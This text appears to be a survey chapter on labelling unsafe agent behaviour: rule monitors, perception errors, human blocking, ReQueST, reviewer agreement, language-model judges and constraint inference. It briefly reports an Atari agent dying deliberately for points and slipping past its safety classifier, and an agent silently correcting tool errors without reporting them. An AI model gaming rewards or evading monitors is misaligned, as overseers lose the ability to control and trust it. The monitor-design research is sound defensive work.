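Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, using 25 categories of risky code with 30 instructions in each. The agent tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed those that could do no harm:

| Category of rule | Flagged | Allowed after review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listing sensitive files | 4 | 4 |
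| Writing risky content to files | 16 | 16 |
| Monitoring the system | 14 | 14 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 24 | 24 |
| All other categories | 275 | 0 |
| Total | 333 | 58 |

Of the 333 alarms, 275 were correct, an overall precision of 83%. All 58 false alarms came from four categories, and those categories produced no correct alarms. Anyone using these labels for training should therefore check the precision of each rule separately.

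Deserialization means rebuilding an object from stored bytes. Python's usual tool for this, `pickle`, can run commands hidden in the bytes, which is dangerous if a stranger supplied them. In the 24 programs that the rule flagged, the bytes were written into the program itself and were harmless. The obvious fix is to add a second predicate requiring that the bytes come from outside the program. But because none of the 24 programs was dangerous, they can't be used to test whether the narrower rule would still catch one that is.

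Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 came from two categories and lacked the intended bug because the agent had written correct code. Another 22 came from the category for side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through how long a program takes to run. The rule for that category flagged only 3 of its 25 programs, so it misses most side channels unless the other 22 programs were also harmless.

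A rule that is sensible in one setting can also be useless in another. King and colleagues recorded their agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a program. They then applied the default rules of Falco, an open-source security monitor for Linux, that could be checked against the recorded calls. Every session, safe or malicious, broke at least one rule, so recall and the false-alarm rate were both 100%. The rule against starting a command shell, for example, fired in 99.3% of safe sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

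Falco's default rules raised false alarms because they assume a long-running server program, which rarely needs to start a shell, read files that look as if they hold credentials, or create hidden temporary files. The agent, which ran in Anthropic's Claude command-line program, does all three in its ordinary work, so the rules detected real events that did not indicate danger. The agent starts a shell to use its tools, opens `/etc/passwd` while loading software libraries, and keeps hidden files as a cache.

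Counting the rules each session broke barely separated malicious sessions from safe ones. A malicious session scored higher than a safe one about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Detectors trained on the same system calls reached 73% to 92%, even on families of attack absent from their training data, so the calls contained evidence that the rules missed. One Falco rule fired in 2.7% of malicious sessions and no safe ones, but it looks for connections to certain reserved internet addresses. King and colleagues had used these addresses as harmless stand-ins for attackers' servers, and a real attacker would have no reason to use them.

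### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write AgentSpec rules. For household tasks, they gave it ten short guidelines and some examples. In their abstract, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. However, in a table in the same paper, they describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall.

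The arithmetic supports the table. Of the 250 risky cases, o1 received 25 as examples, leaving 225 for the test. Catching 215 of those gives a recall of 95.56%. The 70.96% figure cannot be recall on this test, because no whole number of cases out of 225 gives that percentage. It fits precision, since 215 correct alarms and 88 false ones give 215 out of 303, or 70.96%. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have swapped the two names in the abstract. If the test included 225 safe tasks, 88 false alarms would mean a false-alarm rate of 39%, compared with about 3% under the abstract's reading.

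Some of o1's rules were too broad, and others had gaps. It turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. Its rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was holding one, and its rule about stove burners did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

The rules that o1 wrote for coding agents caught 87.26% of risky code. They missed some because o1 had copied its examples too closely. For instance, a rule protecting important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. The test had no set of safe programs, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For self-driving cars, o1 received no example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios. Two of the failures involved traffic lights, and in the third a speed limit for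 bad weather applied only in the fast lane. The rule against collisions worked but was crude, making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A newer model would probably avoid some of these mistakes, but a guideline that doesn't specify which kinds of pouring are unsafe gives any rule writer too little information.

Testing a system with correct versions of its rules can separate bad rule-writing from other faults. *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks, includes such a test. With correct formal rules, the checks caught all 54 unsafe scenarios of the kinds its formal language could express. When models translated the rules, they mainly made errors in combining the predicates and were better at identifying the task a rule applied to. Reviewers of model-written rules should therefore read the conditions most closely.

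RoboSafe has a model write new predicates as the robot works, which leaves no time for that kind of review. Its designers reported that agents using it still completed 89% of safe tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, reports that RoboSafe wrongly stopped 91.00% of 300 safe tasks from the same collection, while AgentSpec's fixed rules wrongly stopped 3.36%. The two groups may have set RoboSafe up differently, but both AgentSpec and RoboSafe did far better in their own designers' tests than in somebody else's, which is a good reason to have an outsider do the testing.

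### When the facts are wrong

Grounding a predicate such as `above_device` means deciding from a camera image whether it is true. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much grounding mistakes can matter. They placed hazards in simulated kitchens and asked eleven models to identify them, first from an image alone and then from the image plus a text description of the objects and their true states. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.5% of the hazards from images and 92.5% with the description. For property damage, such as a phone left in a sink, its score rose from 21.4% to 85.7%. For fire hazards, it scored 100% both times, since a lit stove is easy to see.

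Gemini could therefore recognise most of the hazards it had missed as dangerous when it was given a description of the scene. The comparison slightly favours that explanation, because a description that lists a phone in the sink also draws attention to it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also tested this model on only 100 examples. They found that nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had put none.

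A driving experiment in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) isolates the effect of perception more clearly, because the controllers stayed the same. They finished all 54 scenarios safely with true observations from the simulator, but only 9 with observations from a learned perception model.

In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), models identified objects reliably but were much worse at identifying relations between them, and an object misidentified at the start caused further errors later. In *ViPlan* (2025), even the best models tested were less than 90% accurate on household predicates such as "next to", "open" and "reachable". They did better on "holding" and "inside", which have clearer definitions. Minor hazards are also easy to overlook. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1 had a visual omission rate of 48.0% in scenes with only a minor risk.

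These errors add up when a rule combines predicates. The laptop rule misses a spill if the program gets any one of its three predicates wrong. If each predicate is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the program will read all three correctly in only 73% of spills. The pouring rule lists what may get wet, so if the camera fails to recognise a houseplant, the rule raises a false alarm instead.

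*MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) checks images against 35 safety regulations. In testing, it caught 547 violations, missed 185, raised 75 false alarms and correctly passed 55 safe cases. It wrongly flagged 58% of the safe cases, but the makeup of the test set hid this problem. Precision was still 88% because 85% of the cases were violations. The misses were concentrated in regulations that depend on faint visual cues, fine details of posture or complicated context.

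It therefore makes sense to test each predicate separately before testing the rule. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares predicate values inferred from perception with the true values from a simulator, and measures precision and recall. For rules about time, it also compares the verdicts on the whole trajectory, because a predicate that becomes true one step late may not change the verdict on an "eventually" rule but can violate a rule with a deadline.

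### Labels that show their evidence

A rule can work exactly as written and still produce a misleading label. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents were given arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. One rule labelled a run "verified" if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. This label concerns careful rather than unsafe behaviour, but a safety rule can go wrong in the same way.

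A human reviewer agreed with this label in 67 of 81 runs (83%), but a rule that never awarded it would have agreed in 93%, because the reviewer found real verification in only 6 runs. The actual rule awarded the label in 16 runs and was right in 4. It wrongly gave credit, for instance, to agents stuck in a loop. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other annotators, who had not seen the automatic labels, agreed with each other no better, so part of the problem is that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as verification.

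The rule also missed agents that corrected an error without repeating the calculation. For example, if the calculator returned 29 and the agent carried on with the correct value of 30, the run contained a recovery but no "verification". Claude Opus 4.8 silently replaced the wrong value in 57% of the cases where the researchers' program could tell what had happened to that value.

Adeniji and colleagues argue that every automatic label should include the evidence for it, whether the rule was applicable to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. For the tap rule, the evidence would be the step where the tap opened and the step where the deadline passed. A run in which the robot never touched a tap would be labelled "not applicable" instead of "safe", because it provides no evidence that the robot closes taps. The original label should stay in the record beside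 any correction, so that someone can later count how often the rule was wrong.

Whether a rule applies can also depend on where the agent is working. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an action allowed in a personal workspace may need approval on a shared system. A program that picks the wrong policy can mislabel the action even if it reads that policy correctly. The label should therefore identify both the action and the policy used to judge it.

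### A test procedure

Testing should begin with known violations. For the laptop rule, these would include spills from mugs, jugs and vases onto laptops, tablets and power strips, including some caused by the robot's elbow. Someone who has not read the rules should choose at least part of the set, since the rules' author will tend to think of hazards they already cover. The tester records whether each rule fires and whether it marks the right onset step.

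The tester next adds safe cases that resemble the violations as closely as possible. The easiest way to make them is to change one predicate at a time. For example, the robot tips a full mug over the sink, tips an empty one over the laptop, or carries a full one upright past it. If the rule fires in any of these cases, the tester knows which condition to inspect. The set should also include ordinary runs, because the Falco rules failed on routine behaviour, and it has to be large. If a rule raises no false alarms in 30 independent safe runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

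The tester then tries the unchanged rules on runs from a new setting, such as a different kitchen, camera or agent. Nobody has labelled these runs, so a person must review a random sample, including some that no rule flagged. Reviewing only the alarms would measure precision but would not reveal missed hazards. If nearly every run triggers the same rule, the rule probably describes normal behaviour in that setting.

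For each error, the tester reruns the rules with corrected facts to find out whether the rule or the perception caused it, then repairs the faulty part. The repaired version needs testing on new cases. Adeniji and colleagues revised one of their rules after a first round of review, and it then matched the reviewer's judgement in all 19 runs. They treat that score as an upper limit because they had used the same runs to guide the revision.

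## Collecting labels from human reviewers and interventions

A rule catches only the hazards that somebody thought to write down. A person who sees the household robot drape a damp towel over a heater can recognise the danger without any rule about towels or heaters. But people are slow and make mistakes, and two careful people may judge the same run differently.

### Four ways to ask for a judgement

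A person can block a robot's actions as they happen, mark recordings as safe or unsafe, compare two recordings, or judge simulated behaviour that never took place. Each leaves something different out of the record:

| Form | What the person sees | What goes into the record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking | The current state and the action about to happen | The state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it | What the blocked action would have done |
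| Marking segments | A recording, with time to pause and replay | Safe or unsafe, for the whole segment | The onset step |
| Comparing trajectories | Two recordings | Which one is better | Whether either is safe |
| Judging hypothetical behaviour | A simulated trajectory | A label or score for each step | Proof that the real world would behave the same way |

When a person blocks a robot's action, the block identifies an exact step, but an unnecessary block looks the same in the data as one that saved a laptop from damage. Omissions are also hard to block. A robot turning away from a sink looks harmless unless the person remembers that the tap is on. A reviewer with a recording can rewind to check the tap, but a single label on a long segment doesn't show where the fault occurred, and a very short segment may not show the robot opening the tap.

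Comparing two runs is easy but can hide the fact that both are unsafe. Suppose the robot soaks the laptop in one run, and in another it soaks the laptop and breaks the mug. A reviewer would prefer the first run, so it would be recorded as the better behaviour even though it ruined the laptop. Judging simulated runs avoids real damage, but the labels depend on how accurate the simulation is. If simulated water vanishes when it touches a keyboard, the reviewer may mark a spill as safe.

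### Blocking an Atari agent's moves

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) introduced a scheme in which a person blocks an agent's dangerous actions for a few hours and a classifier then takes over. An agent that learns by trial and reward normally has to cause an accident, or something like it, before it learns to avoid one. They wanted an agent that never caused any. They called an action catastrophic if the person watching would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive very slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

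At each step, the person sees the game screen and the move the agent is about to make. If the move is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its normal reward. A program stores the screen, the proposed move and whether the person blocked it. After a person had supervised the slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, Saunders and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate the person's decisions about which moves to block. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe moves rather than let a catastrophe through. The classifier then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

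Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these outcomes by changing its move at the last moment, so Saunders and Sastry, who watched the agent themselves, needed no skill at the games.

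In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still played well. Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe when it was applied to other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Penalties without blocking were less effective. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot how to avoid them. An agent that has stopped making a mistake no longer sees examples of it, and further learning can overwrite what it knew. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

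Road Runner was harder, partly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier did not block this, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples.

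Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes finding and correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, while an agent with no supervision died at a rate of 0.005. Even at the lowest rate, the agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames, which would be far too often if the deaths were real.

### What the labels cost

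The 4.5 hours were enough because the forbidden outcomes were simple and the untrained agents attempted them often. To estimate the cost in other settings, Saunders and colleagues start from the time per label, *t*, and the number of observations to label, *N*. The total time is:

C = t × N

Most observations are safe, but the classifier needs enough catastrophic ones to learn from. If it needs *K* of them, and one turns up in every ρ observations, then *N* = ρ × *K*, and so:

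C = t × ρ × K

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the training set contained 120 catastrophes. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of labelling time.

Reviewers need more time to collect examples of unsafe behaviour when an agent rarely behaves unsafely. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the rate had been that low from the start, perhaps because the agent had trained in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 333 eight-hour days.

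*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced both *t* and ρ. Reviewers only had to spot when a simulated robot hit an obstacle or crossed a boundary, which took about 0.1 seconds. To keep ρ low, the researchers sometimes started the robot near an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the robot would not quickly learn to stay away. Reviewing took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. At 0.1 seconds per label, reviewers could have given 108,000 labels in three hours, compared with about 20,000 in Pong, so faster judgements made up for a much larger number of observations. Letting a robot collide with obstacles is acceptable in a simulation, but a real robot could damage objects such as a laptop.

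Xu and colleagues also dealt with dangers that blocking an action at the last moment cannot prevent. In one of their tasks, a sliding puck needs several steps to stop, so braking one step before a barrier is too late. Their system predicts several steps ahead, and the classifier checks the predicted states as well as the present one.

A person could also save time by watching only when the robot is in trouble. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), a classifier compares a simulated robot arm's behaviour with an expert's, and the arm stops for a person to check it after enough consecutive steps look unlike the expert's. The person says whether the arm was about to fail and, if so, takes over. A false alarm adds one to the number of such steps needed to stop the arm, and a missed failure subtracts three.

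This reduces the number of observations a person must judge for each failure, which saves labelling work in the same way as a smaller ρ. But the system gets feedback on a missed failure only if the person notices and stops the arm, so someone still has to watch while it adjusts. Its predictions were better than chance in most tests, though they did not improve consistently with more data. Ablett and colleagues estimate that it would be right more often than not if it waited for at least 30 to 50 suspicious steps, depending on the task, before raising an alarm. The tasks lasted only 70 or 80 steps, so the alarm could come after a mug had already emptied.

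The remaining factor, *K*, depends on how much the classifier learns from each example. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording not only that an action was catastrophic but also why. Each label would then take longer to produce, so this helps only if *K* falls by more than *t* rises.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

A program can generate examples of dangerous behaviour for people to label, without waiting for an agent to do something dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) describe one such method, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The program first learns from recorded runs how the environment responds to actions. It then generates trajectories, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of models learns to predict the labels.

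The program generates some trajectories because the models disagree about them, so a person's labels are likely to improve the models. It generates others because the models predict that they are very good, which reveals mistakes before the agent can act on them. For example, if the models have learned that any delivered mug is good, the person may see a simulated robot leave scalding tea beside a toddler and correct the error. The program also looks for trajectories that the models predict are very bad, to supply more unsafe examples, and for trajectories unlike any the person has labelled. The supply of unsafe examples then no longer depends on how often the agent gets into danger, which lowers ρ. Asking the person to label uncertain cases can also lower *K*.

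Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task in which the agent trained in one corner of a map and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from labels on their real training runs had not learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. The test favoured ReQueST, because agents in the training corner rarely came near the trap. It also used a program that always gave the correct label instead of human reviewers.

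Some of the most informative trajectories are physically impossible, such as one where the agent jumps across the map. Allowing these was essential in the navigation task. In a car-racing game, however, ReQueST did best when it generated only trajectories that were possible under its model of the environment. Unrealistic examples may also be harder for a real person to judge.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn how it worked. Labelling took another 10 hours. For each short simulated clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge.

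Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which involved more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

So the labelling took little human time, but the whole procedure took 170 hours, most of it spent on exploration, which the cost formula leaves out. Exploration is more worthwhile if the engineer can reuse it, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, for many tasks in the same environment.

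The form of the label also mattered. With good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, because it ate one in only about 10 of the first 500 simulated runs. The method works best where people can see danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a harder case, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and safe and unsafe states are almost identical.

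### How far reviewers agree

The cost formula treats every label as correct, but another person might have given a different one. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, two specialists judged 216 runs and agreed on 210, or about 97%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged 160 agent runs and agreed on 128, or 80%. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since the LPS-Bench reviewers had a safety criterion written for each case, while the SAGE annotators had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety limits throughout a four-turn interaction.

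More options also leave more room for disagreement. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators assessed requests to an AI system and its possible answers, choosing whether to allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. But an extra option can be worthwhile if it prevents confusion. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests phone-using agents, has a separate label for harmless actions that are incomplete or aimed at the wrong target, so reviewers do not have to count incompetence as safe or unsafe.

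Lin and colleagues' reviewers also usually agreed on timing, and Sun and colleagues found similar agreement on the phone-agent runs they collected. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of those runs. Their kappa for safe or unsafe was 0.78, and their labels for the first unsafe step were an average of 0.41 steps apart.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all cases get the same label. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applied one written safety policy to language models' replies to various attacks. For one set of attacks, they were unanimous on 92% of replies, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.53. For another set, they were unanimous on 80% of replies, yet kappa was 0.73. These figures imply that about 94% of the labels in the first set gave the same verdict, so people labelling at random in those proportions would usually have agreed.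 The labels in the second set were split roughly 59 to 41, so chance agreement was less likely.

### Carelessness and differences of standard

Suppose two people watch the robot carry hot tea past a toddler, and only one marks the run as unsafe. The other may have been looking away, or the instructions may say "keep hot drinks away from children" without giving a distance. It may also be that both watched closely and understood the instructions, but one accepts more risk. A majority vote treats these three causes in the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them because they need different remedies. Careless reviewers need training and quality control, and vague instructions need rewriting. If the reviewers' standards really differ, someone has to decide whose standard to use, or how to accommodate both.

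The reviewers recognised the mislabelled Road Runner frames as mistakes and corrected them in 20 minutes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found disagreements that rechecking the labels would not remove. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies by language models to invented mental-health messages. Their reliability scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

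The pattern suggests that the psychiatrists applied different standards rather than rating carelessly. A careless rater is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, but these differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they also gave coherent reasons. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Averaging their scores can produce a score that none of them would agree with. For example, if one gives a reply 1 because it fails to send the user to emergency services, and another gives it 5 because it keeps the user talking, the average is 3.

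Recruiting a demographically balanced panel may not capture such differences. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item, in which agreement was low but raters' demographics did little to predict their ratings. Earlier studies cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do. Shared guidelines and expertise may increase agreement. In image-safety data analysed in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), on average about four in five experts gave the same rating, while demographic groups of non-expert raters agreed less with one another.

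Oesterling and colleagues propose a way to find why annotators disagree without asking them to explain their decisions, which people often can't do accurately. They describe each text by which of 483 concepts it contains, such as ammunition, and fit a simple, readable model to each annotator's past labels. If one person's model depends on the user's question and another's depends only on the AI system's answer, one of them has probably misunderstood the task. If both depend on the answer but give different weight to profanity, the instructions may be vague or the annotators' standards may differ. These fitted models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. But vague instructions and differing values are hard to separate, because writing a clearer rule often means choosing one person's values over another's.

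Most of this evidence comes from text and images. People will probably disagree less about a soaked laptop than about a reply to someone in crisis, but they may still disagree about how close a robot with hot tea should get to a toddler. Every reviewer's label is therefore worth keeping, because a single combined verdict hides whether reviewers disagreed and in which direction.

### Asking about safety and preference separately

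Agreement also depends on what reviewers are rating. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people who reviewed agents' use of software tools gave identical ratings 91.5% of the time for risk but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. If they had only chosen the better run, their disagreements about helpfulness would have obscured the information about risk.

Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training language models with human feedback, collected separate comparisons of how helpful and how harmful replies were, along with a safe or unsafe label for each reply. One model learned to predict helpfulness (the reward) and another to predict harmfulness (the cost), and the language model was then trained to get high reward while limiting cost. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that errors in the two predictive models build up when an agent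 must take a long series of actions, as a robot does. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on preferences and safety labels, without comparisons of harmfulness.

PreSa gives each recorded segment a score, which is positive if the new policy is more likely than the original one to take the actions in it. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the score is:

score = β × Σ log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

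Here π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, π₀ is the original policy, the sum runs over the steps of the segment, and β is a constant. PreSa then calculates how well the policy fits the person's safety label, *y*, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe:

fit = sigmoid(y × (score − average score))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit is high if the policy has made a safe segment more likely than average, or an unsafe one less likely. Training looks for the policy that best matches people's preferences while keeping the average fit above a minimum, δ. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything up to 1 is acceptable, and reduced the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. But because δ applies to the average fit, a few unsafe segments can remain likely.

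Gong and colleagues also tested merging the two judgements by marking a segment as good only when it was both safe and preferred. In the family of simulated tasks that includes the drone, training on the merged labels gave an average reward of 0.06 and a cost of 1.70, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for PreSa. Many safe segments counted as bad because the other segment in the pair was preferred, so the policy learned little about safety or the task.

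They then collected real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. They asked for each kind of judgement in a separate session and shuffled the clips so that one judgement would not influence the other. People rated 85% of PreSa's driving as safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference and 63% for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to driving. Each method had only ten runs for each of three training attempts, so the gap between 85% and 77% amounts to a few runs and is modest evidence that asking separate questions helps.

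### Language models as reviewers

Using a language model as the reviewer saves most of the human time spent on labelling. The model may also need few or no labelled examples, because it already has general knowledge of what is dangerous. Felicia and colleagues' judge for coding agents is one such reviewer. People still have to check its labels, and the result depends on how they treat disputed cases.

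In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 matched individual annotators' labels 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other, so by that measure it is about as good as another person. But on the 128 runs where both annotators agreed, its label differed from theirs 19 times. In *LPS-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 matched the human verdict on 202 of 210 runs, or 96.2%, after the researchers left out the 6 disputed ones. Leaving them out is reasonable because they have no agreed label, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. *AgentBoundary* uses a looser test, counting a model's score as agreement if it is within one point of the person's.

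When few runs are unsafe, a judge that labels every run safe can score well on overall agreement, just as never awarding the "verified" label would have beaten Adeniji and colleagues' rule. The check should therefore include recall and the false-alarm rate.

Labelling individual steps may be harder for a model than judging whole runs. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares one person's labels with GPT-OSS-120B's on 56 steps from agent runs. The person marked 11 steps as planning and the model marked 22, with a kappa of only 0.22. The sample is small and the labels describe types of behaviour rather than danger, but a judge that matches people on whole runs still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to label onset steps.

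Models and people can check each other's labels. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two language models independently decide whether an agent should carry out each action, ask the user or refuse. The researchers settle any disagreements between the models and check the entire test set. In *Guarding with Judgment*, a model gives an additional opinion after two people have labelled a case. The model disagreed with the people in 932 cases where they had agreed with each other. Those cases went to a further review, along with the 4,032 on which the people disagreed.

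Comparing two models does not reveal mistakes that both make. If each misses 10% of unsafe runs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. If they miss the same runs, both will miss the full 10%, and they will agree on every unsafe run. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between. In a scheme like SAFETY SENTRY's, researchers don't see a shared error as a disagreement, but they can catch it if it is in the test set, which they check.

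The same problem arises when the judge resembles the system it is judging. When Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only images, it missed most property hazards, such as a phone in a sink. A robot controlled by that model might well leave the phone there and then have its run labelled safe by the same model reviewing the same images. Asking the model for reasons is not a dependable check, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

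To look for shared errors, people should label a random sample of runs, including some that every model passed. The engineer can then compare the judge's recall on agents built from the same model with its recall on other agents. Giving the judge information that the agent did not have also helps. Gemini recognised most of the property hazards once it also had a text description of the scene, so a judge with access to the simulator's records could catch many mistakes that it would repeat if it had only the camera image.

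## Inferring what is unsafe from demonstrations

A person can also teach a robot what is safe by doing the task properly while the robot records it, without judging the robot's behaviour. Suppose the owner of the household robot carries full mugs across the living room and always goes round the table with the open laptop. The recording, called a demonstration, contains the owner's positions and movements, but no label marking the space above the laptop as unsafe. A blocked action or a marked segment identifies behaviour that somebody objected to, whereas a program learning from a demonstration has to infer what is unsafe from the routes the owner did not take.

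The inference depends on the detour being less efficient than the direct route. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if an expert does a task as efficiently as the constraints allow but passes over a more efficient way, that way must break a constraint that the program doesn't know about. Working out that constraint is called constraint inference. To find the more efficient ways, the program needs to know in advance how actions change the world and what the reward is, for instance that shorter routes are better.

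### From a detour to a forbidden cell

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the expert usually, but not always, chooses runs with a high reward. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a run is:

P(run) = e<sup>R(run)</sup> / Z

Here R is the total reward of the run, and Z is the sum of e<sup>R</sup> over every run the expert could make. Forbidding a cell removes all the runs that pass through it, so Z shrinks and each remaining run becomes more probable. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the constraint that makes them most probable is the one that removes the largest share of the predicted runs without removing any demonstration.

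Take a room divided into four rows and three columns. The owner starts at the left end of row 2, carries a full mug to the right end of the same row, and can change rows only along the left and right edges. Each step has a reward of −1. The laptop is in the middle of row 2 and a power strip is in the middle of row 4. The owner would never carry water over either, but the program knows about neither hazard. Without doubling back, there are four possible routes:

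| Route | Steps | Predicted share, nothing forbidden | Predicted share, laptop cell forbidden | Demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 4 | 10.5% | 46.8% | 5 |
| Row 2, over the laptop | 2 | 77.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 10.5% | 46.8% | 5 |
| Row 4, over the power strip | 6 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 0 |

At first the program predicts that more than three-quarters of the runs will go straight over the laptop, but none of the ten demonstrations does. Forbidding the laptop's cell would make the demonstrations together about three million times as probable, compared with only 1.15 times for the power strip's cell, so the program forbids the laptop's cell first.

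The program then repeats the search. Row 4 is now the only route without a demonstration, and forbidding it would raise the probability of each demonstration from 46.8% to 50%. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when a new one would bring the predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations. They calculate the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A threshold of 0.1 worked well in their grid tests. In this room, the first constraint narrows the gap by 1.50 and the second would narrow it by only 0.07, so the program stops and never labels the power strip as unsafe.

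Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Even if row 4 were safe, the owner would use it only about 6% of the time, so there would be a 52% chance that none of ten demonstrations used it. An owner who always took the shortest permitted route would never use it, so no number of demonstrations of this task could reveal the power strip. A program that forbade row 4 still could not identify which of its three cells was dangerous, because the route passes through all of them.

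A different task can reveal the hazard. If the owner has to carry a mug from one end of row 4 to the other, the shorter route goes over the power strip, so a detour through row 3 is evidence that this route is unsafe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from, to constraint inference. The method needs no demonstrations that break the constraint, and its tests include one on a real robot arm.

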